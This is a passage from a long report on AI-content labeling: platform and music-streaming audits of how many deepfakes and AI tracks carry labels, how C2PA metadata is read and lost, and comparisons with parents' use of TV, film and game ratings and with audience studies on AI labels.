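Accounts that post AI content in bulk had slightly less of it labeled. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that automate their posting. In one month they published more than 43,000 posts, most of them made with AI, and drew 4.5 billion views. The study found no label on 55% of the AI content, and only one account holder in ten labeled consistently. TikTok had added labels to less than 1.38% of the AI content.

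Misinformation was labeled much less often. In October 2025, professional fact-checkers examined posts from six large platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. According to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, only 16.5% of the false or misleading posts that contained AI images or video had any visible label. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison with TikTok's figures, but the gap between one half and one sixth is large, and one would expect such a gap if people declare AI when they have nothing to hide.

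### The 2026 audit

By the summer of 2026, all four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues audited were also adding labels automatically. The team opened new accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August and collected 10,722 public posts by searching for 20 keywords. Fifteen keywords named sensitive subjects, such as "war", "migrants" and "putin", and five concerned AI itself, such as "madewithai". Three of the researchers coded 500 of these posts, a random sample of 125 from each platform.

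Of the 400 posts found with sensitive keywords, 43 were identified as deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) had an AI label. Half of all the deepfakes with a view count, including those found with AI keywords, had more than 160,000 views.

The study's abstract calls the labels "platform-applied", but the 14 include any that uploaders added with the platform's tool. On Instagram and TikTok, where the data show who added each label, uploaders added about 40% of them. If the same share applies to the 14, the platforms' software labeled only about eight of the 43 deepfakes.

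The sample included so few deepfakes that the 33% figure is rough. By standard statistical estimates, the true share for posts of this kind could be between about 20% and 48%. The coders counted a post as AI only when they found clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. They also saw only posts that were still online, and platforms delete some deepfakes.

Labels were much more common on posts that the team found by searching for AI keywords. People who write "madewithai" under a video are presumably also willing to disclose AI use to the platform, and less likely to have removed signs of it from the file.

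The second part of the audit resembled an undercover shopper test. On 21 September the researchers asked ten popular AI tools for a "hyperrealistic" image or video of a person walking down the street. They uploaded the 17 resulting files from an empty account with standard settings and checked for an automatic label 24 hours later. YouTube took only the videos, so there were 59 uploads. The platforms labeled 36 of them, or 61%.

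| Platform | Test uploads that got a label | Collected posts with a label, sensitive keywords | Collected posts with a label, AI keywords | Labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 19% | 74% | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5% | 33% | 82% |

The middle columns can't be used to rank the platforms, because nobody knows how much AI content each platform holds. Instagram may label more posts partly because it has more AI posts to label. The upload column is a fairer comparison, but each result comes from a handful of files uploaded from one account on one day.

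X came last on every measure except visibility. It is also the only one of the four that doesn't require uploaders to declare AI content, though it lets them do so.

### Whether platforms are improving

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, had run a larger upload test twice before. In October 2025 it published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools. TikTok labeled only videos made with its in-app tool.

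Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports the second round, which was run in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved since October.

Instagram had the best result in the September audit, and the choice of tools doesn't explain this. Five of the audit's files came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the same three companies as in March, and Instagram labeled all five. That is a small sample, but a platform that still labeled only one file in seven would almost never label all five. TikTok and YouTube also scored higher in September than in March, though YouTube's gain is too small to mean much with eight uploads.

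Labeling software has improved quickly. The EU's marking rules, which took effect between the two tests, may have helped, and so may the bad publicity. But the software hasn't made the same progress on the deepfakes that people come across. It labeled well over half of the test files but probably about a fifth of the real deepfakes on sensitive subjects. The most likely reason for the gap is that the test files came straight from the AI tool, with their signals intact.

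### How platforms read signals and lose them

Most automatic labels depend on provenance signals, and the most important standard for these comes from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes how the system works and where it breaks. In outline:

1. The AI tool writes a record into the file that names the tool and describes how it made or edited the content. It signs the record cryptographically, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
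2. When someone uploads the file, the platform looks for the record and checks the signature against a list of trusted certificates.
3. If the record names an AI tool, the platform can add a label.
4. The platform compresses the upload and saves its own copy, which may not include the record.

The uploader can also delete the record before step 2, and a screenshot never had it.

Even an intact record helps only if the platform looks for it. Some AI tools instead use an older, simpler metadata tag from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains many of the failures in Indicator's March test. Instagram apparently looked for the simple tag but not for C2PA records, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest looked for both but couldn't interpret the more complicated C2PA records that Google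 uses. An image from Google's Gemini could therefore go unlabeled on Instagram, and one from Meta AI could go unlabeled on LinkedIn, although both companies had marked their files. IPTC recommends that AI tools add both the tag and a C2PA record.

This was still happening in September. Fifteen of the 17 test files contained a machine-readable signal, and 18 of the 23 missed labels were on those files. TikTok failed to label both files from OpenAI, X failed to label those from Meta and from TikTok's sister app CapCut, and YouTube failed to label a video from X's Grok. Only the Gemini files were labeled on every platform. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read the machine-readable data for internal purposes without showing users anything.

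After the September test, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts and found that most of the signals were gone. The remaining ones were those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could still detect, such as Google's SynthID, a watermark hidden in the image itself, which helps it survive compression. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label back into the file. The Washington Post had similarly found in 2025 that no platform it tested kept the C2PA data on its video, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

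A fake that someone downloads from Instagram and reposts on X will usually arrive without metadata, even if Instagram had labeled it. The label could be lost each time the fake is reposted, and the most popular fakes tend to be reposted the most.

China's rules require AI companies to put a hidden label in each file and platforms to record their own grade there too. In the September test, all three files from the video and image tools Kling and HappyHorse contained the metadata entry "AIGC - Label 1". This looks like the required hidden label, with 1 presumably standing for the highest grade, "confirmed". The result is a small piece of evidence that AI companies comply, but it doesn't show how well Chinese platforms carry out their own checks. The entry did little good outside China, where the four platforms tested labeled only four of the 11 uploads of these files.

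Software can look for traces of AI in the picture or sound without any metadata. YouTube introduced such a system in May 2026, and the share of labeled posts rises sharply among videos uploaded there from July on. The system may also explain why YouTube labeled a video from the tool Luma, whose files had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. Because the software makes mistakes, YouTube lets creators remove a label based on it alone, but not one based on firmer evidence. This lets honest creators correct errors, but it also lets dishonest ones remove correct labels.

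Better metadata would not tell viewers whether a post is true, as *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses. For example, a genuine video of a 2019 flood can have a perfect C2PA record and a caption that dates the flood to last night.

### What a missing label tells a viewer

Suppose that 20 of 100 posts are deepfakes, that a platform labels 33% of those, and that it never labels anything by mistake. Then 6.6 deepfakes have a label and 13.4 don't. The unlabeled posts are those 13.4 and the 80 genuine ones, which makes 93.4. The chance that an unlabeled post is a deepfake is

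13.4 / 93.4 = 0.143

or about 14%. Before the viewer looked for a label the chance was 20%, so finding none should reassure her only slightly.

In general, if *p* is the share of posts that are deepfakes and *c* is the share of deepfakes that have a label, the chance is *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*). With *p* at 20%, it falls like this:

| Share of deepfakes with a label | Chance that an unlabeled post is a deepfake |
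|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 16.5% (as for AI misinformation in October 2025) | 17% |
| 33% (as for deepfakes on sensitive subjects in August 2026) | 14% |
| 61% (as for test uploads in September 2026) | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |
| 96% | 1% |

The chance that an unlabeled post is a deepfake falls slowly at first as a platform labels more deepfakes. If a platform doubled its coverage from 33% to 66%, one in 13 unlabeled posts would still be a deepfake. It would need to label 96% of deepfakes before a viewer could be 99% sure that an unlabeled post wasn't one.

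The pattern is similar in the audit, though with fewer fakes. Of the 400 posts on sensitive subjects, 43 were deepfakes (nearly 11%), and 14 of those had a label. Removing the 14 leaves 29 deepfakes among 386 posts, or 7.5%. The actual share among unlabeled posts would be slightly higher, because some AI posts that weren't deepfakes also had labels and should be excluded from the 386.

This figure is an average over all deepfakes. If makers of war propaganda strip the metadata from their files and never tick the AI-disclosure box, a missing label on war footage is almost no evidence that the footage is real.

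If a platform rarely labels posts by mistake, viewers can be nearly certain that a labeled post is AI-generated, as they could with the 14 labeled posts in the audit. But they can be misled if they also assume that unlabeled posts are not AI-generated.

### Unlabeled music

Streaming services have a better chance than social media of checking everything, because music reaches them through a limited number of record companies and distributors. They also receive a lot of AI music. In November 2025 the French service Deezer reported 50,000 AI tracks a day, 34% of all new music, according to Time's *AI slop is threatening musicians* (2026). By July 2026 the share was 50%, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*.

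AI-generated tracks made up a third of new uploads to Apple Music but less than 0.5% of listening, according to *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026). Even so, many listeners have some without knowing. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users surveyed thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's own data suggest that 57% of people do have some. This is compatible with the low share of listening. If one track in 200 is AI-generated, someone with 170 randomly chosen tracks has a 57% chance of having at least one.

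The services have taken different approaches to labeling:

- Deezer has run detection software on its catalog since June 2025 and tags what it finds, whatever the uploader declares. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the company's researchers acknowledged the software recognizes only songs from certain AI tools.
- Apple Music relies on the record company or distributor to fill in its tags, which it is changing from optional to compulsory.
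- YouTube Music has labeled songs that AI "primarily" created since October.
- Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles in August. Anadolu Agency (2026) reports that it doesn't apply the badge unless listeners might take the artist for a human.

In *Label the slop*, published in Music Business Worldwide in June 2026, Tim Ingham described hearing a song by an act called Sunlashed in a clothes shop and looking it up. Deezer tagged it as AI-generated, but Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music didn't.

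A report by one of the three major record companies, which The Guardian obtained in December, found the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026), AI tracks with millions of plays had no label on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer or Tidal, and the same release could be labeled on one service but not on another. The examples included two well-known AI acts, Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue. The report rated Deezer the most consistent.

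The record company has an interest in this result because AI tracks compete with its artists. In July the major companies called for a ban on AI songs in charts around the world, as Tate reports in *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned* (2026). A company that wanted stricter rules would look for the most embarrassing examples, and a list of examples can't show what share of AI music is unlabeled.

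However, the services' replies make the examples hard to doubt. YouTube updated the tracks the newspaper had asked about. Deezer said that some uploaders use special tools to remove the traces its software looks for, and that a future update would probably catch these tracks. Spotify stood by its approach, but some acts that presented themselves as human musicians still had no badge when the story appeared. Apple said it was notifying the companies that had delivered the tracks so they could review them and add the tags.

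Apple's answer shows that making tags compulsory changed little, because the company that leaves off a tag still decides whether one was needed. Deezer's approach gives that decision to someone who gains nothing from a missing tag, which is probably why it came out best in the report even though its software can be fooled.

Tidal has abandoned labels for fully AI-generated songs and said it would remove the songs instead, starting 9 December. More than 43% of its uploads over the previous three months were AI-generated. But a ban needs the same detection software as a label, and listeners will be even more likely to assume a person made a song the software missed if the service claims to have no AI songs.

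### A shop counter for AI labels

For AI labels, the upload is the closest equivalent to the shop counters where the FTC sent its teenagers. When a platform receives a file, it can read the file's signals and add a label before anyone sees the post.

Anyone can run an upload test, and it costs little. A journalist at Indicator and a few academics are among those who have run useful tests so far. They named the platforms, as the FTC named the chains, and the companies that responded to Indicator's first audit didn't dispute its findings. Claire Wardle, a communications researcher at Cornell, told Indicator that researchers and regulators need to audit regularly and can't assume a feature works just because a company has launched it.

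Checks on music labels could also be tested when a distributor delivers a track, but an outside tester would have to release fake songs through a distributor. So far, outside pressure has come from people who look for unlabeled songs and complain, which works in the same limited way as Xiao's list of games without loot box labels. YouTube fixed the tracks that a newspaper asked about, but there is no reason to think it fixed the rest.

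A regulator could do this more thoroughly, and in Europe it has some legal basis for doing so. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to elections. The act lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do this but doesn't require it.

The Act also requires platforms to enter their moderation decisions in a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the database has no filter for labeling decisions. They could analyze only Instagram's entries on synthetic media, and 99.97% of those concerned posts that Instagram had removed or demoted. The platforms' official channels for researchers also leave out AI labels, so the auditors had to scrape the labels from the posts. An official would learn more about how often a platform labels AI videos by uploading a few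 dozen of them than by searching the database.

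## What parents understand of ratings and do with them

A correct label helps a parent choose a film only if she has heard of the rating, knows what it means, looks at it before she chooses, and lets it affect her decision. Surveys often merge these four steps, so a parent who "uses" film ratings may check every film and refuse half of them, or may only have noticed a PG-13 on a poster once.

Understanding and use of ratings are harder to measure than awareness. Pollsters can find out whether parents have heard of a rating just by asking them. They need a test question to find out whether parents understand it, and they need to watch the family, or at least question the children, to find out whether parents act on it. Rating bodies have mostly just asked the parents.

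### What parents tell the rating bodies

Some of the fullest recent figures on how parents understand and use ratings come from American television. Programs get one of six age grades, from TV-Y (all children) to TV-MA (mature audiences), and may also get letters for their content, such as V for violence and D for suggestive dialogue. In September 2024 Hart Research polled 1,062 parents online for the TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board, which the television industry set up to oversee the ratings. The trade associations for film (the Motion Picture Association), broadcasting (NAB) and cable (NCTA) reported the results to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, in *Joint Comments re TV Ratings System and the Oversight Monitoring Board* (2026).

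In that poll, 91% of parents had heard of the ratings, 91% said they understood them, and 83% said they used them. Use was highest among parents of children aged 6 to 10 (88%) and lowest among parents of teenagers (76%). Practically everybody who had heard of the system claimed to understand it, which is suspicious given its eleven grades and letters. Fewer than half claimed to understand it very well.

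Similarly, 91% of parents told the film studios' association that ratings help them choose. An industry paid for each of these polls, but this probably didn't distort the awareness figures much. The FTC, which had no stake in the results, surveyed parents about games for its 2007 report on violent entertainment and found that 87% knew of the ESRB ratings and about three in four said they used them.

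The bigger problem is that few parents like to tell a pollster that they ignore a system meant to protect their children. Whoever pays for the poll, it is likely to overstate how much parents use ratings.

### When somebody checks

In 2004, the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy nonprofit, surveyed 1,001 parents for *Parents, Media and Public Policy*. The survey tested whether they understood the label FV, which means "fantasy violence" and appears on children's programs such as superhero cartoons. Only 12% knew that it had something to do with violence, and 8% thought it stood for "family viewing", although it had been on American screens for about seven years.

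A parent who thinks FV means "family viewing" instead of "fantasy violence" is worse off than one who has never noticed the label, because she reads a warning as a recommendation. Only about one in four parents of children aged 2 to 6 could name any rating that meant a program was suitable for that age.

The foundation also asked about the V-chip, a device that blocks programs by their rating. Broadcasters encode the rating in the signal, and the television compares it with the limit the parent has set. A parent who blocks TV-PG also blocks TV-14 and TV-MA. She can also block by content letter, for example blocking TV-14 programs with violence but not those with suggestive dialogue. Sports, news and advertisements have no ratings, so the limit doesn't apply to them. Since January 2000, every new set of 13 inches or more has had to contain the chip.

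By 2004, 74% of parents had bought a television since that date, so nearly all of them owned a V-chip, but only 15% of all parents had ever used one. More parents didn't know they had the chip than knew and didn't use it. 39% had bought a new set and didn't think it had a V-chip, while 20% knew they had one and hadn't used it.

Some parents who knew about the V-chip still couldn't use it. When researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center gave families televisions with V-chips, only 27% of the mothers could work out how to program them. Setting the chip took several steps through confusing menus.

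| Step | What parents told the industry's pollster, 2024 | What Kaiser found, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard of the TV ratings | 91% | 80% |
| Know what they mean | 91% say they understand them | 12% knew that FV concerns violence |
| Consult them | 83% use them | 50% had ever used them, 24% often |
| Block programs with them | 40% (V-chip, cable or satellite controls) | 15% (V-chip only) |

The two columns come from surveys done twenty years apart with different questions, so comparing figures across a row means little. The numbers fall much faster down the column for Kaiser's survey, mainly because it tested what parents knew, while the industry's poll relied on parents' own reports of what they knew.

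Blocking has become more common, according to the industry's figures. The share of parents using a V-chip or cable or satellite controls rose from 26% in 2020 to 40% in 2024, and 59% used controls on phones, apps or streaming services. This rise is believable, because a streaming service can ask for an age limit when a parent sets up a child's profile and then apply it to everything. The associations also report that 98% of parents who had used a V-chip or similar controls found them useful. Kaiser found the same of 89% of users, at a time when only 15% of parents had used the chip. People who have managed to set up a device usually like it, so neither figure covers the parents who gave up or never knew they had one.

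The best evidence of how parents apply ratings comes from children. Dalton, Ahrens and colleagues surveyed more than 4,500 pupils in grades 5 to 8 for *Relation Between Parental Restrictions on Movies and Adolescent Use of Tobacco and Alcohol* (2002). Most of them were between 10 and 14, well below the R rating's limit of 17. Only 16% said their parents never let them watch R-rated films, 53% described partial restrictions, and 31% said they had no restrictions.

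The study shows that parents who know the ratings usually negotiate at home, and that few treat an R as a firm limit. It doesn't prove that parents ignore the rating, because partial restrictions may be quite reasonable. A father may decide, for example, that his thirteen-year-old can handle a particular war film if they watch it together.

### Parents who don't complain

The trade associations cite the small number of complaints about television ratings as a sign that the system works. In a notice asking the public how well the ratings serve parents, the FCC (2026) also remarked on how few there were. It gave both 11 and 12 as the number of relevant pieces of correspondence in the Monitoring Board's latest annual report.

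That could mean that parents are content, or that they don't know where to complain. The FCC's 2019 review supports the second explanation. It found the Monitoring Board "insufficiently accessible and transparent to the public", as Cablefax reported, and according to The Washington Times (2019) the board had no telephone number. The board has since launched a new website and begun publishing annual reports, and it now takes complaints by phone and email.

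The Parents Television Council, a group that campaigns against sex and violence on television, says the parents it talks to have never heard of the board and don't know that networks rate their own programs. The council contrasts this with films, which it believes "an independent body" rates, although the studios' trade association runs the film board. Even professional campaigners can be unclear about who assigns a rating.

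In 2019, Congress asked the FCC how well television ratings matched the programs. The agency couldn't reach a definite conclusion in the 90 days it had, according to TV Technology's *FCC Unsure of TV Content Ratings Accuracy*. Broadcasting & Cable's *FCC Can't Say if TV Content Ratings Are Accurate* reports that nearly all commenters outside the industry were dissatisfied with something. People who write to a regulator about television ratings aren't typical parents, but parents who say in an online poll that they understand the ratings may not be typical either. The FCC suggested that the board that oversees the ratings add random checks of programs to the surveys it already ran. This was sensible, since parents can't judge the rating of a program they haven't seen.

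### Why parents ask for descriptors

Parents consistently say they want to know what is in a film or game more than they want an age rating for it. Bushman and Cantor reviewed national polls of parents in *Media Ratings for Violence and Sex* (2003) and found that a large majority favored ratings based on content. Eight years later, a research team led by the psychologist Douglas Gentile surveyed 2,392 parents through two polling firms and found the same preference. Iowa State University's *Parents prefer media content ratings system in national study* reports that parents were glad to have ratings, but the age-based system did not meet their needs.

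The preference makes sense, because parents mind different things and an age grade doesn't show the reason for it. The television industry accepted this argument early on, adding content letters to its original age-only system after advocacy groups and politicians objected.

However, the FV result shows that people can prefer descriptors and still not understand the ones they get. The age grades are easier to understand, because a parent who has never read an explanation of TV-14 can guess that it has something to do with being fourteen, but is unlikely to guess what FV means. The film board's descriptors avoid this problem by using ordinary words, such as "brief strong language", and Dutch discs use pictures.

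Even parents who understand an accurate content descriptor can't always use it to decide at what age a child should see the content. Gentile's team conceded this, as the law firm Wiley Rein pointed out in a client newsletter. A first-time parent who reads "fantasy violence" may have no idea whether that is fine for a five-year-old. An age rating gives her a default, which she can depart from based on the descriptor.

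Somebody also has to choose which subjects get a descriptor. In its 2026 notice, the FCC asks whether parents know that programs rated for young children may include gender identity themes, and whether such programs should carry a description. Some parents would want one, while others would object to it as a warning. The existing letter descriptors are less divisive because nearly all parents accept that someone might want to know about violence and sex in advance.

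A grade alone therefore leaves out what parents value most. A label that gives only a level of AI use has the same shortcoming. An "AI-Assisted" label on a song doesn't show whether AI made a few seconds of strings or all the backing vocals, and a listener might care about only one of these.

### "Includes Random Items"

The loot-box label is written in plain words, but people still have trouble understanding it when a game carries it. Some games lack the label, which is a separate problem.

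The ESRB chose the plainer label "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)" over the term "loot box". GamesRadar's *The ESRB will now call out loot boxes in game ratings* quotes its 2020 explanation that fewer than a third of parents had both heard of a loot box and knew what it was. The ESRB also wanted a phrase that covered card packs and other random purchases.

But people can read the words without knowing what they refer to. Garrett, Drummond and colleagues tested the label experimentally in *Current loot box warnings are ineffective for informing consumers* (2023) and concluded, in a passage quoted in Xiao's audit of the labels, that consumers "do not appear to understand" it. A Cosmos article on the research adds that such labels "fail to generate a perception of harm". If the label is meant to inform people rather than alarm them, only the first finding counts against it.

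The wording is one likely reason. *Response to the Regulation of Video Games*, a 2022 public-health paper, contrasts "random items" with "violence" and "gambling", words buyers already understand. The label doesn't explain what is random, so buyers have to look it up on the rating body's website. It also omits the price, the odds and when in the game the offer appears. Xiao notes that PEGI gives its other descriptors a picture, such as a fist for violence, but prints this one as plain text, which makes it look less serious.

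The label may also give information that few parents wanted. The ESRB says its research found that parents worried far more about a child being able to spend real money than about the purchases being random. Game players and enthusiasts had asked for the extra words, "(Includes Random Items)". A parent who wants to stop all spending already knows enough from "In-Game Purchases". The words in brackets matter only to a parent who would let a child buy a new outfit for a character but not gamble on getting one.

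Such a parent also needs to recognize a loot box. Hall, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Can consumers accurately identify loot boxes and loot box receipts?*, tested 595 adults, mostly Americans. The participants first judged ten statements, such as "Players can choose what rewards they receive from loot boxes", which is false. They then received a definition and saw ten screenshots from games and ten receipts, half of which involved a loot box.

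The researchers scored each person on how well they told the real cases from the others, from 0 for guessing to a maximum of about 2.77. The averages were 1.62 for the statements, 1.49 for the screenshots and 0.97 for the receipts. In a test this short, those averages correspond to roughly eight right answers in ten for the statements and screenshots and seven in ten for the receipts, compared with five for guessing. Hall and colleagues describe people as "only slightly above chance", which is about fair for the receipts but understates how well they did on the screenshots.

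Parents did worse than non-parents on all three tests. On the statements, parents averaged 1.44 and non-parents 1.72. The gap is small, but the label is meant to help parents, and they did worse among both people who play games and people who don't. The general public would probably score lower than this sample, because the participants came from an online research panel and 519 of the 595 played video games at least occasionally. Only 31 were parents who never played.

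Many stores save a credit card by default, so a father may first learn of his son's purchases from an emailed receipt. If the receipt lists an item such as "2,000 Crystals", even a father who read the label when he bought the game may not connect the charge with the label.

In 2026 PEGI began counting paid random items, such as loot boxes, toward the age grade, and games that sell them now get at least a PEGI 16. According to Video Games Chronicle's *All games with loot boxes in them*, this would move the EA Sports FC football series from PEGI 3 to PEGI 16 unless its publisher removed the loot boxes. The ESRB refused to follow. It keeps such features on a separate line of the rating and said "it could be confusing" if anything besides content influenced the age, as Wccftech's *The ESRB Won’t Follow PEGI in New Ratings Rules Over Loot Boxes* reports.

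Both boards have a point. Parents look at the age, and shops and consoles can enforce it, so PEGI has moved the information to where it is most likely to have an effect. But a parent who sees a 16 on a football game may look for violence, find none, and decide that the rating is silly. That parent may then take a 16 less seriously on a violent game. PEGI's change will work best if the box gives the reason next to the number, in clearer words than "random items".

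### Labels that attract

A restrictive label could also attract the people it is meant to keep away, which is called the forbidden-fruit effect. Psychologists explain it by reactance, the tendency to want a choice more when somebody threatens to take it away. The tainted-fruit effect is the opposite prediction, that a warning makes a program look unpleasant or harmful, so fewer people want to see it.

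In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), Bushman and Stack tested whether warning labels attract viewers or put them off. People read descriptions of television programs, some with a warning label and some without, and said how much they wanted to watch each one. Warnings made violent programs more appealing.

The effect depends on age. Bushman and Cantor's 2003 review also included a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies, that covered many such experiments. Restrictive ratings tended to put off children under about eight and attract older children, especially boys. A later Dutch study, *Age and Violent-Content Labels Make Video Games Forbidden Fruits for Youth* (2009), found the attraction even in younger children. Nije Bijvank, Konijn and colleagues gave 310 children aged 7 to 17 descriptions of made-up games, and the children were keener on a game when it had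 a higher age label or a symbol for violence.

These studies asked children what they would like to play or watch when the label was one of the few things they knew about it. In real life, children have also seen the trailer and heard from their friends. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof looked for the effect again in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (2012) and didn't find it. Unrated DVDs heavily outsold the rated versions of the same films, but this doesn't establish the effect, because buyers may have wanted the extra scenes and not cared about the missing rating.

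The effect is therefore probably real in the laboratory and smaller outside it. It matters less for parents, because the label doesn't restrict them. If a father can see why a game is rated 18, the rating is unlikely to make him buy the game for his daughter, though she may ask for it more often.

In a 2006 experiment with viewers of different ages, Bushman found that warning labels, which discouraged people from watching, increased interest in violent programs, while information labels, which only described the violence, did not. This suggests that age grades are more likely than descriptors to attract children, which is another reason to prefer descriptors, or at least to keep them beside the grade.

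AI labels should carry little of this risk, since they forbid nothing and a teenager gains no status by listening to a song marked "AI-Assisted". A label that warns people not to trust or share a video is closer to a prohibition and could provoke some reactance, though people who share a video because they believe it have different motives from a boy who wants to see a horror film.

### From heard of to acted on

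If AI labels follow the same pattern as age ratings, people will learn to recognize them quickly. Nine in ten parents know of television ratings, which appear on screen for 15 seconds, so an "AI" mark on songs and videos that people see every day should become at least as familiar.

Whether people understand a label will depend on plain words beside the symbol. The record industry's suggested icons, "AI" and "ai", are about as hard to guess as FV. Listeners will probably gather that a computer was involved but miss the difference between the two grades. Some may read the lowercase icon as the same mark in a different font. A few words such as "AI vocals" would be clearer, and would also serve as the kind of descriptor that parents keep asking for in film ratings. Apple's four tags could supply such words, but the label planned for listeners is just "Made With AI".

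People won't use even a plainly worded label if they have nothing to decide. Parents of young children use television ratings most, and they are also the ones who choose what their children watch. A listener who wants only human singers has a similar decision, and a streaming service could let her make it once, as a parent sets an age limit on a child's profile. Two grades would then be useful, because she could block "AI-Generated" and keep "AI-Assisted". The V-chip's history suggests few people would find such a setting in a menu, so a service that wanted people to use it would have to offer it at sign-up.

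Someone scrolling past a war video usually isn't choosing anything, so there is no obvious point at which the label would affect what they do. Meta's High Risk warning does come at such a point, because it appears when a person tries to share the post.

A good test of whether people understand the music labels would be to play them a song, show the lower-case icon, and ask who is singing.

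## What audiences make of AI labels

Researchers who test AI labels usually show people a post or an article, with or without a label, and ask whether they believe it, like it or would share it. Only a few studies have compared labels that stand for different amounts of AI, and the case for two grades instead of one rests on them.

### What a second grade changes

The clearest comparison comes from an early study, Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024). About 3,000 people in the United States and Britain rated ten news headlines for accuracy and said how willing they were to share them. A control group saw no labels. Everyone else saw the same label on the AI-written headlines, but the researchers defined it differently for different groups.

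| What people read about the label | Change in ratings compared with no label (six-point scales) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.10 |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |
| AI wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources | No detectable change |
| AI polished the text of a journalist's article | No detectable change |

People given no definition of the label reacted much like those who had read that AI did everything. When Altay and Gilardi asked what such a label usually means, people agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article. The researchers concluded that readers distrust headlines with this label because they assume full automation.

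This is the best evidence for a second, milder grade. A newspaper that used AI to tidy its sentences loses some trust if its only available label is "AI-generated", but the researchers detected no loss when readers knew how small AI's part was. The gain is small, though, because a milder grade can at most avoid the loss caused by the harsher one, which is a tenth of a point on a six-point scale, or about 2% of its range.

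Some audiences would like even more grades. In group interviews described in *Written input for the AI Office Working Group 2* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2025), Dutch news audiences suggested separating fully AI-generated content, "partially AI-assisted work" and "low AI-augmented material". Readers in Altay and Gilardi's study seemed to need only two grades. They rated a headline about the same whether AI had polished or drafted the article, and became skeptical only when AI had written all of it.

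The record industry draws its line at the lead vocal instead. If listeners read "AI-Generated" as these readers did, they will assume software made the whole track. The second grade would then protect a band that uses AI strings from that assumption, but a songwriter who uses a synthetic singer would be no better off than under a single label.

Later research also finds that people care how much AI went into something. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 325 and 371 people, on content labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The content was identical and only the label differed, according to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*. People engaged less with content under either AI label, but the drop was significantly smaller for the AI-enhanced one.

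The milder grade had a negative effect here, unlike in the headline experiment. The two teams measured different things, and someone can believe a post that AI polished and still be less inclined to reply to it.

We still don't know whether people who see both grades in one feed can tell them apart. Altay and Gilardi gave each participant a single definition in full sentences, then asked what the label meant and repeated the definition in case they had missed it. Listeners who glance at a lower-case "ai" beside a song title don't get that kind of explanation.

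### Symbols, words and detail

In the European Commission's user tests, a word such as "modified" helped people recognize the basic icon, but the result is hard to weigh because CADE reports neither how many people were tested nor how much the word helped. The tests also measured recognition of an AI icon, which is easier than telling two grades of it apart. Still, the result suggests that people may confuse the record industry's "AI" and "ai" labels.

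In 2025, Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs that varied in tone, color and icon, position and amount of detail. According to the summary in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), every design convinced people that AI had generated or edited the content. People trusted some labels more than others, but no design changed how much they engaged with the post.

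Almost any visible label will therefore get the basic message across, but it is harder to find words that people don't read as an accusation. In a survey by Epstein and colleagues (also described by Höltervennhoff and colleagues), people correctly linked "AI Generated" with AI, but they thought "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" meant that somebody intended to mislead them. People interpret even neutral wording in different ways. In a focus group of 14 people described in *AI generated or AI modified*, some thought AI-labeled content was trendy, some took it for advertising, and some assumed it was fake.

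*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) tested how 105 people responded to AI images whose labels had basic, moderate or maximum detail. People found the more detailed labels more transparent, but they engaged with the images just as much whatever the level of detail.

Long disclosures can lower news readers' trust. Helberger and colleagues mention an experiment in which trust was highest with a two-sentence disclosure and lower with a five-sentence one. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) summarizes research, possibly the same experiment, in which readers preferred detailed disclosures and checked sources more often after reading them, but trusted the news less and were less willing to subscribe.

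Parents also want detail in film ratings, but a list of the jobs that AI did may cast doubt on a work's makers in a way that a list of a film's contents doesn't. Lower trust isn't always bad, because it can lead readers to check the sources, as many supporters of disclosure hope they will.

People may not always care which part AI made. *Made with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of Instagram advertisements, found no difference between disclosing that AI had made the image and disclosing that it had made the text. But few people care who wrote an advertisement, and a fan is more likely to care who sang a song.

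### Whether labels change belief

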